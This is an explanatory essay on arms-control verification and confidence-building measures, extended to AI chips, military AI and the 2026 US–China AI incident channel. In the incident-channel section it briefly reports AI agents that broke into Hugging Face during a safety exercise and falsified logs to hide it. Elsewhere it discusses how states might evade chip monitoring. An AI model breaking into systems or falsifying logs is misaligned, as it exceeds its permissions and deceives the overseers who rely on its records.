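The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) attributes the difference to two properties. The first is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, whereas Jervis applied the idea to offensive and defensive weapons. Distinguishability depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where armed forces deploy it and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. The second is integration, meaning how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector would learn about things other than the technology itself. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated.

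Inspections are more necessary when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and more dangerous when the technology is deeply integrated into the military and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed class over time, so they counted 29 episodes.

| | Low integration | High integration |
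|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian uses** | Few obstacles to agreement. *2 episodes: long-range missiles since 1970, space technology before 1970* | Inspections are risky but less necessary. *16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery* |
| **Hard to tell them apart** | Agreements need intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them. *6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology* | The "dead zone": agreements need inspections that states cannot tolerate. *5 episodes: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970* |

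Only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, falls in the dead zone, and it has no inspections. States limited many of the widely used weapons that are easy to recognise, but they protected their secrets by relying entirely on their own intelligence-gathering in eight cases and by restricting what inspectors could see in others. After the Korean War, for example, inspectors could count incoming weapons only at designated ports.

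Technologies can move between classes. In 1962 American analysts could identify the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the space programme and the armed forces used the same rockets and launch pads. Two years later, talks on freezing missile numbers failed because the Soviet Union refused the inspections the United States wanted. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The two countries then limited missiles without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe give much of the credit to this change in the rockets, while Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Both changes happened in the same few years, so their effects are hard to separate.

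During talks in 1978 and 1979 on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also damage one. American negotiators insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could disclose too much about American satellites.

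### Nuclear technology, biotechnology, drones and AI

Satellite photographs alone cannot show whether a uranium enrichment plant serves power stations or bombs. But nuclear technology has few other uses, and its owners usually keep it separate from everything else, so a foreign inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials complained that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets from their nuclear companies, but Vaynman and Volpe found no mention of wider military risks. The officials also saw that inspections would help them by showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

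Military and civilian uses are as hard to tell apart in biotechnology as in nuclear technology, and biotechnology is much more widespread. Inspectors would have to visit drug companies and universities as well as military laboratories, and could learn trade secrets or how a country protects itself against disease. After the discovery of the huge Soviet biological programme, the United States had good reason to want inspections in Russia. But according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, it opposed a stronger inspection system in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

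Many military drones look the same as civilian ones. An inspector checking that a factory makes no armed drones could learn how its best civilian models work and how many military drones the country could build in a war. A rival could use that information to compete with the factory, and to bomb it if war broke out.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as difficult. The purpose of a military AI system may be visible only in its code, and a state that showed the code to a rival could reveal how its other weapons and commercial products work. They call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable" and suggest restricting how states use AI instead of what they possess. Other states could then watch for the effects of forbidden actions without inspecting the software, but Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a state could respond only after the damage was done.

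This forecast by Vaynman and Volpe is less well supported than their historical findings. They left out technologies that only make other weapons work better, such as electricity and communications, and AI mostly belongs in that group. They also assume that an inspector would have to examine algorithms, but most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with the chips.

### Checking how AI chips are used

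Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, which should make large training runs easier to monitor. If a limit covered every large run, inspectors would also not have to tell military from civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles to avoid working out which ones an army might use, but this would have done too much harm to their economies. A limit on large training runs would do much less harm, though it would still give up some civilian benefits of AI.

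Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how states could check compliance with rules on AI that uses chips on this scale. RAND released their study as a working paper, before formal peer review. They start from confidential declarations of what each large group of chips has done. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- the declared work happened as described;
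- it obeyed the rules;
- the declared chips did no other large-scale work;
- there are no large hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will look for whichever of these four is easiest to fake. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four.

| Layer | What it would observe | What it could give away | What was missing in 2025 | How a state might evade it |
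|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The models, data and code that the chips run | Models and data, if the protection fails | Chips secure enough to resist a government | Tampering, or flaws hidden in the design |
| Devices on the network | Data passing between chips | The same | Devices both sides trust, and methods for analysing the data | Tampering, or disguising one job as another |
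| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and similar signals | Activity levels; models too, if inspectors re-run work | Suitable sensors and reliable estimates of normal use | False records, or work too small to stand out |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever employees know | Unrelated secrets | Programmes that protect staff from their own government | Using a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Unrelated secrets | A reliable way to detect lies | Choosing and preparing good liars |
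| National intelligence | Messages, hidden sites and informants | Anything the spies find | Evidence that other countries can check | Concealment |

Inspectors could use physical sensors to account for the work a data centre's chips do. Suppose a centre has 100,000 chips, and inspectors estimate their monthly work from the centre's power use. If the estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which is large-scale by Baker and colleagues' definition. In a centre with 10,000 chips, the same error would hide the work of only 500, so larger data centres need more accurate sensors.

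Inspectors would also need to check that the declared work took place, which they could do by repeating random parts of it. If 5 per cent of the steps in a training run were false, repeating 60 steps chosen at random would expose at least one false step about 95 per cent of the time. This works only if false steps produce results that differ from the records when inspectors repeat them, and a government might invent records that still pass the test. Researchers have designed further checks against this, but in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed it as an open problem.

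The most sensitive secrets are the models themselves. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have stolen the thing the agreement was supposed to limit. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing such data in a guarded room. The inspecting side would supply the computers so that it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the room's walls, wires and doors so that little more than a "pass" or "fail" could leave. This resembles the idea behind the INF sensor, and it could greatly ease the trade-off between transparency and security. But a computer is harder to vet than a missile sensor, and both sides would be looking for hidden channels.

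Proof from the chips themselves would give the fullest view. A chip could be designed to start only with approved system software and then sign a record showing which model it ran on which data. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. According to Intel, researchers in 2024 found 55 weaknesses in the versions of such technology made by Intel and its competitor AMD. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

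Getting rival states to trust a verification chip is at least as difficult as engineering one. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, over suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Chinese officials who suspect an ordinary commercial chip are unlikely to welcome one that an American company has redesigned to report on its user.

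### What inspectors could do without new technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that access can often make up for missing technology. With existing technology, inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. But these inspections would show foreign governments where the data centres are and how their owners protect them. Remote methods that would reveal less were at least a year or two away at the time of writing.

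One such method would let a chip prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner would not have to give an exact address. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could have another computer answer in the chip's place.

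Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between chips. Groups of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only slow links to the outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, which involves sending small amounts of text, but they would be very inefficient at training a large model together. Inspectors would examine the cables and equipment without seeing any code, so the state would reveal little. The main threat to this method is research on training models over slow connections, which companies have commercial reasons to pursue.

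A third proposal is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor sealed in a box with an AI chip. The processor could compare samples of the chip's memory with the declared work, and the box could destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing a simple version that reports location would take one to two years, and that producing it in bulk and fitting it to existing chips would take another. The processor could be much simpler than the AI chip, and so easier to secure. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a weakness in the design, and a device that can disable a rival's chips is a possible weapon. Baker and colleagues suggest that disabling chips should require the approval of several parties.

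All of these methods become less useful as AI improves. Developers learn to get the same abilities from fewer chips, and a training run spread over many small sites is harder to find. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might eventually have to watch sites with only about 5,000 chips. Inspections would then reach further into the civilian economy and reveal more. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot keep a given ability out of reach forever, but it could show governments what the newest models can do and give them time to prepare defences.

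Military data centres are the hardest places to inspect. A rule on all large training runs would have to cover chips that belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies, because an exemption would give states an obvious way to cheat. But inspectors could learn much more than how a state trains its models, including which intelligence it analyses and how it plans operations. The reasons Soviet and American officials had for protecting their weapons factories from inspection would apply at least as strongly to these data centres.

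### Checking what a weapon's software does

A state could obey every rule on large training runs and still build weapons that choose their own targets. The software that recognises a tank in a drone's video can be small enough to run on the drone, and training it may need only a few chips. Baker and colleagues say that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes, and that their methods do not necessarily cover it. Scher and Thiergart leave lethal autonomous weapons to other researchers.

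To find out whether a drone can attack without human approval, an inspector would have to study its software. That could show a rival how the drone recognises targets, and therefore how to fool it. The finding would also hold only until the state replaced the software, perhaps with a version it had kept for use in war. A secure chip in each drone might prove that the approved version was still running, but the state would have years between inspections to tamper with the drone.

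Limiting behaviour, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest, is easier when others can see it. Radar can show that a drone has flown too close to a ship, but nobody watching a missile strike can tell whether an officer or software chose the target, and the attacking state could claim either. The nuclear powers' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions are also hard to verify, because a rival could confirm them only by looking inside the command systems that each government most wants to hide.

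## Confidence-building measures

Rivals that cannot agree on inspections may still agree to confidence-building measures (CBMs). These are steps, such as notifications, hotlines and exchanges of information, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. A treaty that cuts each side to 1,000 missiles is arms control because it limits the weapons themselves, while a promise to announce missile tests in advance is a CBM.

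States use four main kinds of CBM: hotlines and regular meetings, notification of exercises and launches, exchanges of information about forces or laboratories, and rules of conduct for when ships or aircraft meet. CBMs are easier to agree on than arms control because they don't require governments to give up weapons, but for the same reason, accepting one is weaker evidence of a government's intentions.

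### What makes a gesture convincing

Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that a conciliatory gesture reassures a rival only if a state planning to exploit that rival would be unwilling to make it. In his model, two states deal with each other twice, with more at stake the second time. An exploitative state may cooperate at first to win trust, then cheat. A harmless state can set itself apart by taking a first step large enough that an exploiter would rather cheat at once, but small enough that the harmless state could withstand being wrong about its rival.

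The payoffs of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma show why a sacrifice alone does not prove that a state is harmless. A rival's trust raises a harmless state's payoff from 2 points to 4 in the stag hunt, and an exploitative state's payoff from 1 to 5 in the prisoner's dilemma. If a gesture to win that trust took 3 points from either kind of state, the exploiter would still gain by making it, but the harmless state would lose. To work, the gesture must take more than 4 points from an exploiter and less than 2 from a harmless state. Letting foreign observers watch an exercise might meet this condition, because it removes the surprise that only an attacker needs.

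A gesture can still help if some exploiters copy it. Suppose a state thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is harmless, but will hold back only if that chance is at least two-thirds. Suppose also that every harmless state would make the gesture, and so would half the exploiters. Out of 100 possible rivals, 60 harmless ones and 20 exploiters would make it, so a rival that makes it has a 75 per cent chance of being harmless, which is enough for the state to hold back. If all the exploiters copied the gesture, the estimate would stay at 60 per cent.

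Many CBMs are instead meant to prevent accidents between states that still distrust each other. Even a state that hopes to exploit its rival rarely wants an accidental nuclear war, so it has good reason to tell the truth about a bomber that has strayed off course. Messages that take little effort to send can be believable when both sides want to avoid the same outcome.

| Kind of measure | Example | Cost to a state planning an attack |
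|---|---|---|
| Communication | The 1963 hotline | Almost none |
| Rules of conduct | The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | Small: it loses a way to harass its rival |
| Notification | The 1986 Stockholm rules, with observers and inspections | Large: it may lose surprise |
| Information exchange | Annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention | Small, because nobody checks them |

### The hotline

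During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev could take half a day to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried typed messages, not speech, which gave each side time to translate accurately and think before replying.

The American and Soviet governments exchanged about 20 messages on the Moscow-Washington hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards it were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was entering the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria,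 and Johnson sent the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

The hotline helped clear up a misunderstanding, but it could not settle a real conflict of interests. Nobody can know what would have happened in 1967 without it, since the two governments could also have used their embassies. It probably mattered most in the *Liberty* incident, because the aircraft were already in the air.

### Incidents at sea

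For much of the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other by cutting across each other's paths, aiming guns and missiles, and flying aircraft low over the other side's decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan.

In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would stay clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. Sean Lynn-Jones concluded in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents had become rarer. Much of the evidence comes from the navies' own accounts, but the agreement held up in October 1973, when the two fleets had some 150 ships in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war and avoided a serious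 collision.

The agreement worked mainly because neither navy wanted to lose a ship to an accident. It was less effective at preventing deliberate collisions. In 1988, two Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ones that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

China and the United States agreed on similar rules for ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015. In 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese pilots had carried out more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Chinese officials object to the American flights themselves and have little interest in rules that would make them safer, which some Chinese analysts compare to giving a speeding driver a seat belt.

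### Announcing exercises in Europe

Military exercises are good cover for an attack because they give a government an innocent reason to move troops and ammunition to a border. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, agreed to announce land exercises 42 days in advance if they involved at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers if they involved at least 17,000 troops. Any of these states could also demand an inspection in another, which had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours.

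Letting rivals observe military exercises comes closest to Kydd's costly signal. A government planning a surprise attack could not safely invite its victim to watch, while a government that was only training its army lost little by doing so. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Soviet governments had refused such visits for decades, so Western governments learned something new about Mikhail Gorbachev from the inspection. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the other changes he was making at the time.

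The Stockholm rules would not have covered Able Archer, since that exercise involved headquarters staff and few troops in the field. Later versions, known as the Vienna Document, lowered the thresholds but still exempted short exercises called without warning the troops involved. States could also stay just below a threshold. Before the 2017 Zapad exercise, Russia and Belarus announced about 12,700 troops, when 13,000 would have obliged them to invite observers, but Western estimates were several times higher.

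In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation for the Russian troops near its border. Russia did not give one, and said that its forces in Belarus were there for an exercise. Some of those forces invaded Ukraine later that month. The rules did not stop a government willing to break them, but Russia's failure to explain was another warning that the exercise was not genuine.

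### Declarations about biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, but in 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year. They now report on high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and any past weapons programmes. The commitment to report is political rather than legal, and nobody is responsible for checking that the reports are true.

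Only about 70 of the treaty's 139 members submitted any reports between 1987 and 1995. The share of members filing in a single year did not pass half until the early 2020s, and in recent years a little over 100 of nearly 190 members have filed. Some governments that do not file have no relevant laboratories and few officials to fill in forms, so a missing report is only weak evidence of bad intent.

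A report is also weak evidence of good intent. The Soviet Union began filing reports in 1987 but left out its secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in its 1992 declaration. American arms-control specialists also complained that their government had not declared the secret biodefence projects that *The New York Times* revealed in 2001, an omission that made the projects look worse.

The declarations are more useful for comparison with other sources than as proof. An analyst can check a country's list of laboratories against its scientific publications and satellite photographs, and ask about any building missing from the list. The Soviet programme shows that this achieves little without a right to visit the building.

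### Proposals for military AI

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed confidence-building measures for military AI in their 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security. The most developed is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. A captain who meets an uncrewed vessel has no counterpart on board to radio, so states could agree in advance on how such vessels should behave and signal when they come close to others.

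The rules in the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement would be harder to apply to autonomous vessels than to crewed ships. An admiral can order crews not to aim their guns at foreign ships, but developers would have to build the same rule into software and test it, and the software might still meet situations they had not foreseen. A rival that knew a vessel's rules could also exploit them. For example, if an uncrewed boat always gave way, fishing vessels could force it off course.

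Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems, for example with a light, so that others can recognize them. A mark is easy to fake, since an operator could switch on autonomous control without changing the light. Keeping autonomous weapons out of agreed areas, such as a disputed stretch of sea, would be stronger evidence of restraint. A rival could see a violation without examining any software, and a state that planned to use the weapons there would have to give up that plan to comply.

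One proposed confidence-building measure is for governments to say publicly that they test military AI thoroughly, and to share some of their methods. A government could describe a test without revealing the weapon, which avoids much of the transparency–security trade-off. It also has a selfish reason to help rivals make their weapons reliable, because an unreliable one might attack it by mistake. American officials reasoned this way in the 1960s, when they spoke openly about the locks that prevented unauthorised use of their nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones.

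Horowitz and Scharre propose that states promise to keep humans in control of any nuclear launch and agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. A government that never intended to hand over the launch decision gives up little by making the promise. The restriction on vehicles would require Russia to give up its nuclear torpedo, so Russian acceptance would be significant but is unlikely. Because this restriction would limit weapons, it also goes beyond confidence-building into arms control.

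### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Governments that endorse it say they will review the legality of military AI, test it rigorously, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. The first version included a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons, which the United States dropped from the version that other states endorsed in November 2023.

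The declaration mostly commits friendly governments to things they say they already do, so it fails Kydd's test as a signal to rivals. It may still shape practice, because an officer who wants more time for testing can cite it, and allies whose forces will fight together have good reason to compare methods.

The Netherlands and South Korea tried to include more countries through a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the following year, 61 states endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments wanted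 responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while their adversaries moved ahead.

Support fell as the texts became more specific, but the United States changed its position after a new president took office, so the fall does not show how states would respond to any particular rule.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. A year later it called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, separate from the older talks on autonomous weapons. All member states could take part, including those that had not endorsed the American declaration, but their task was to exchange views, not negotiate limits.

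After Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed that military AI required prudence and responsibility. The statement did not define human control, but each government can now cite the other's public acceptance of the principle.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

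After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to DawatMedia24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*. The first session took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. A Chinese commerce ministry statement, reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, names Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as heads of the dialogue. They also lead their countries' trade negotiations.

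At the end of Xi's visit, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese State Council texts, which are nearly identical and only a few sentences long.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
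| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, he and Xi had agreed to use the term. *US-China AI hotline* (Mint) reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is mostly harmless, but an official who took "super intelligence" in the narrower sense used by researchers might not report an accident with an ordinary model.

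The two governments also disagree about what the talks might lead to. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi, however, spoke of a responsibility to keep it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman later called the dialogue an important path to global governance of AI, with a central role for the United Nations. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two governments can hold these positions and still warn each other about accidents, but they have little room to agree on common rules.

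Bessent gave more detail on the plans in a November speech in New York, saying he expected the two governments to warn each other promptly of serious incidents and to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

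Earlier nuclear agreements specified what had to be reported and through which channel. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the explosion of a nuclear weapon, which is a fairly clear threshold. In 1987 they agreed to open centres for exchanging notifications, and the American one is staffed day and night. Notification can still fail. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible American missile, and aides brought Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase.

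An AI incident is harder to define than a nuclear explosion. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should quickly learn of anything affecting nuclear command.

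The lower threshold would produce many more reports. VOA mentions an incident in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. A similar attack on a Chinese company would call for a warning to Beijing under Triolo's threshold, but might not under Chan's if the damage were small. Triolo adds that both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents before they could warn each other.

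Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. That would cover far more than the Biden–Xi statement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the meeting included this agreement. According to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

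Even Bessent's version has no clear scope. A rule about "any military decisions" would apply to a drone choosing a target, while one about "major military actions" might be satisfied if a general approved a campaign and software chose every target in it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington has not explained which it means. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would check compliance. As things stand, either government would struggle to prove that the other had broken the understanding.

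The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed the November round for the 27th. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a result, and it was not publicly clear whether the meeting had taken place. In an article for the Chinese news site Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would be a more demanding subject than warnings.

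The trade negotiators running the dialogue, Bessent and He, meet often and have access to their presidents, but a trade dispute could delay talks about accidents. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week, although the two presidents still promised more cooperation on AI. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thinks the relationship may not allow much more than September's modest results, and that the talks could serve as a confidence-building measure by helping both governments understand the risks.

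### Cheap talk and unanswered calls

Critics of CBMs say that they reveal little about a state's intentions, because an exploitative state will offer them as readily as a harmless one. The biological declarations and most promises about military AI support this criticism. It applies less to measures meant to prevent accidents, since these do not require either side to believe in the other's good intentions, as when Johnson told Kosygin where American aircraft were going.

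Modest measures can also lead to more demanding ones. In 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and other European states promised to give 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops, with no inspections. In 1986, at Stockholm, they nearly halved the troop threshold, doubled the notice period and accepted inspections. That agreement took a new Soviet leader, so the early promises were probably not enough on their own, but they gave diplomats a working system to build on.

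A more serious objection is that CBMs fail when states need them most. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone senior in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has also suspended military talks to protest against American support for Taiwan. A better hotline will not help when a government uses silence to show anger or keep a rival cautious.

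Governments can also be slow to report their own mistakes. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it, and India did not publicly admit the accident until two days later. An AI company or its government would have similar reasons to delay, such as embarrassment, legal liability and the fear of revealing which attacks work.

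Defenders of such channels can answer that they take almost no money or effort to keep open and are worth having if they work even once. The Soviet and American governments kept using their hotline, and their navies kept meeting, through years of hostility, which supports this argument. But Soviet and American leaders had learned from the Cuban missile crisis how dangerous a misunderstanding could be, and China and the United States have had no comparable scare.

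A government could also misuse an incident channel for AI by attacking a rival's power grid with an AI agent and then calling to say that the agent had escaped. An attacker would lose nothing by apologizing, so the rival could apply Kydd's test and ask the government to shut the agent down, hand over its logs and help repair the damage. A state that had suffered a real accident would lose some secrets by agreeing, while one that had planned the attack would have to abandon it and expose its methods.

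## Common and cooperative security

A hotline or an incident channel leaves each side free to plan for war with the other. In the early 1980s some European politicians wanted to go further and make the rival's safety an aim of policy. A commission led by Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, adopted a report called *Common Security* on 25 April 1982. According to SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985), the report's basic idea is that no country can make itself safe in the long run by deciding alone about its forces, because its safety also depends on how its adversaries react.

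*Common Security* (2007), an entry in a lexicon of Asian security terms, lists the commission's six principles:

- every nation has a legitimate right to security;
- military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes between nations;
- nations should show restraint in their policies;
- no nation can become secure through military superiority;
- common security requires cuts in weapons and limits on their quality;
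- governments should not make arms talks depend on other political events.

Palme wrote that a state must seek security "not against the adversary but with him", and the commission wanted common security to eventually replace deterrence. As a first step, it proposed removing battlefield nuclear weapons from all territory within 150 kilometres of the line between the two alliances in Central Europe.

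The American political scientist John Steinbruner used the phrase "cooperative security" in a 1988 article. According to another entry in the lexicon, *Cooperative Security* (2015), he chose it to distinguish his idea from common security, and mostly recommended that both superpowers adopt defensive military postures. Carter, Perry and Steinbruner (1992) extended the idea to all the major military powers in *A New Concept of Cooperative Security*. They saw the existing treaties on missiles and European forces as a beginning, but noted that little of this reached beyond Europe.

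Common security is therefore mainly a political principle, while cooperative security is a plan for what armed forces should look like. Many people use "cooperative security" much more loosely. *Cooperative Security* (Cohen and Mihalka, 2001) quotes Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, who used the term to mean a general preference for consultation over confrontation and transparency over secrecy. That definition would cover almost any diplomacy.

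Both ideas differ from three older arrangements that also involve promises between states.

| Arrangement | Whom the members fear | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance, or collective defence (NATO) | A state outside the group | To defend each other if it attacks |
| Collective security (the League of Nations) | Any member that attacks another | To act together against the attacker |
| Deterrence by agreement (the ABM Treaty) | Each other | To leave each other able to retaliate |
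| Common and cooperative security | Each other, and each other's fear | To keep forces that cannot attack by surprise |

### Three premises

The case for the approach rests on three claims:

1. Neither side can be safe while the other is afraid.
2. The main danger between them is a surprise attack.
3. They can arrange their forces so that neither can attack by surprise and both can still defend themselves.

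If all three are true, a state gains by making its rival safer, even if it cares nothing for the rival's people.

The first claim follows from the security dilemma, since a frightened state arms and keeps its weapons on alert. Supporters of deterrence answer that fear also keeps the peace. Fear of retaliation does give a state a reason not to attack, and that fear can remain. Only the fear of being attacked regardless of what it does has to be removed, because it gives the state a reason to attack first.

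The second claim fit Central Europe in the 1980s. In *Cooperative Security* (International Encyclopedia of Political Science, 2019), Steinbruner recalls that Soviet forces there were evidently ready to occupy Western Europe if war came. Western analysts gradually accepted that Soviet leaders might not intend to start a war, and might only mean to defend their country as the Second World War had taught them to. The claim fits other rivalries less well, for instance when a strong state slowly bullies a weak one or openly prepares an attack.

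An example with invented numbers shows how the third claim could work. Two states have 20 tank divisions each, and an attacker needs twice as many as the defender to succeed. If all the divisions stand at the border and a surprise attack catches the defender with only eight ready, the attacker has enough. Suppose instead that both states agree to keep five divisions at the border and the other 15 farther back. Bringing those 15 forward takes ten days at a steady rate. If inspectors notice the movement after two days and the defender starts moving too, the attacker has eight divisions against five, which is too few, and its relative advantage shrinks from then on. The arrangement gives the defender time to respond, but if the defender waits until the fourth day, the attacker has 11 divisions against five, which is enough.

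Cooperative security works for tanks because they are slow and visible. Nuclear missiles do not have to be massed at a border before an attack, so cooperative security has always had less to offer for them, mainly taking them off alert or moving warheads away from their launchers.

### The Soviet cuts of 1988

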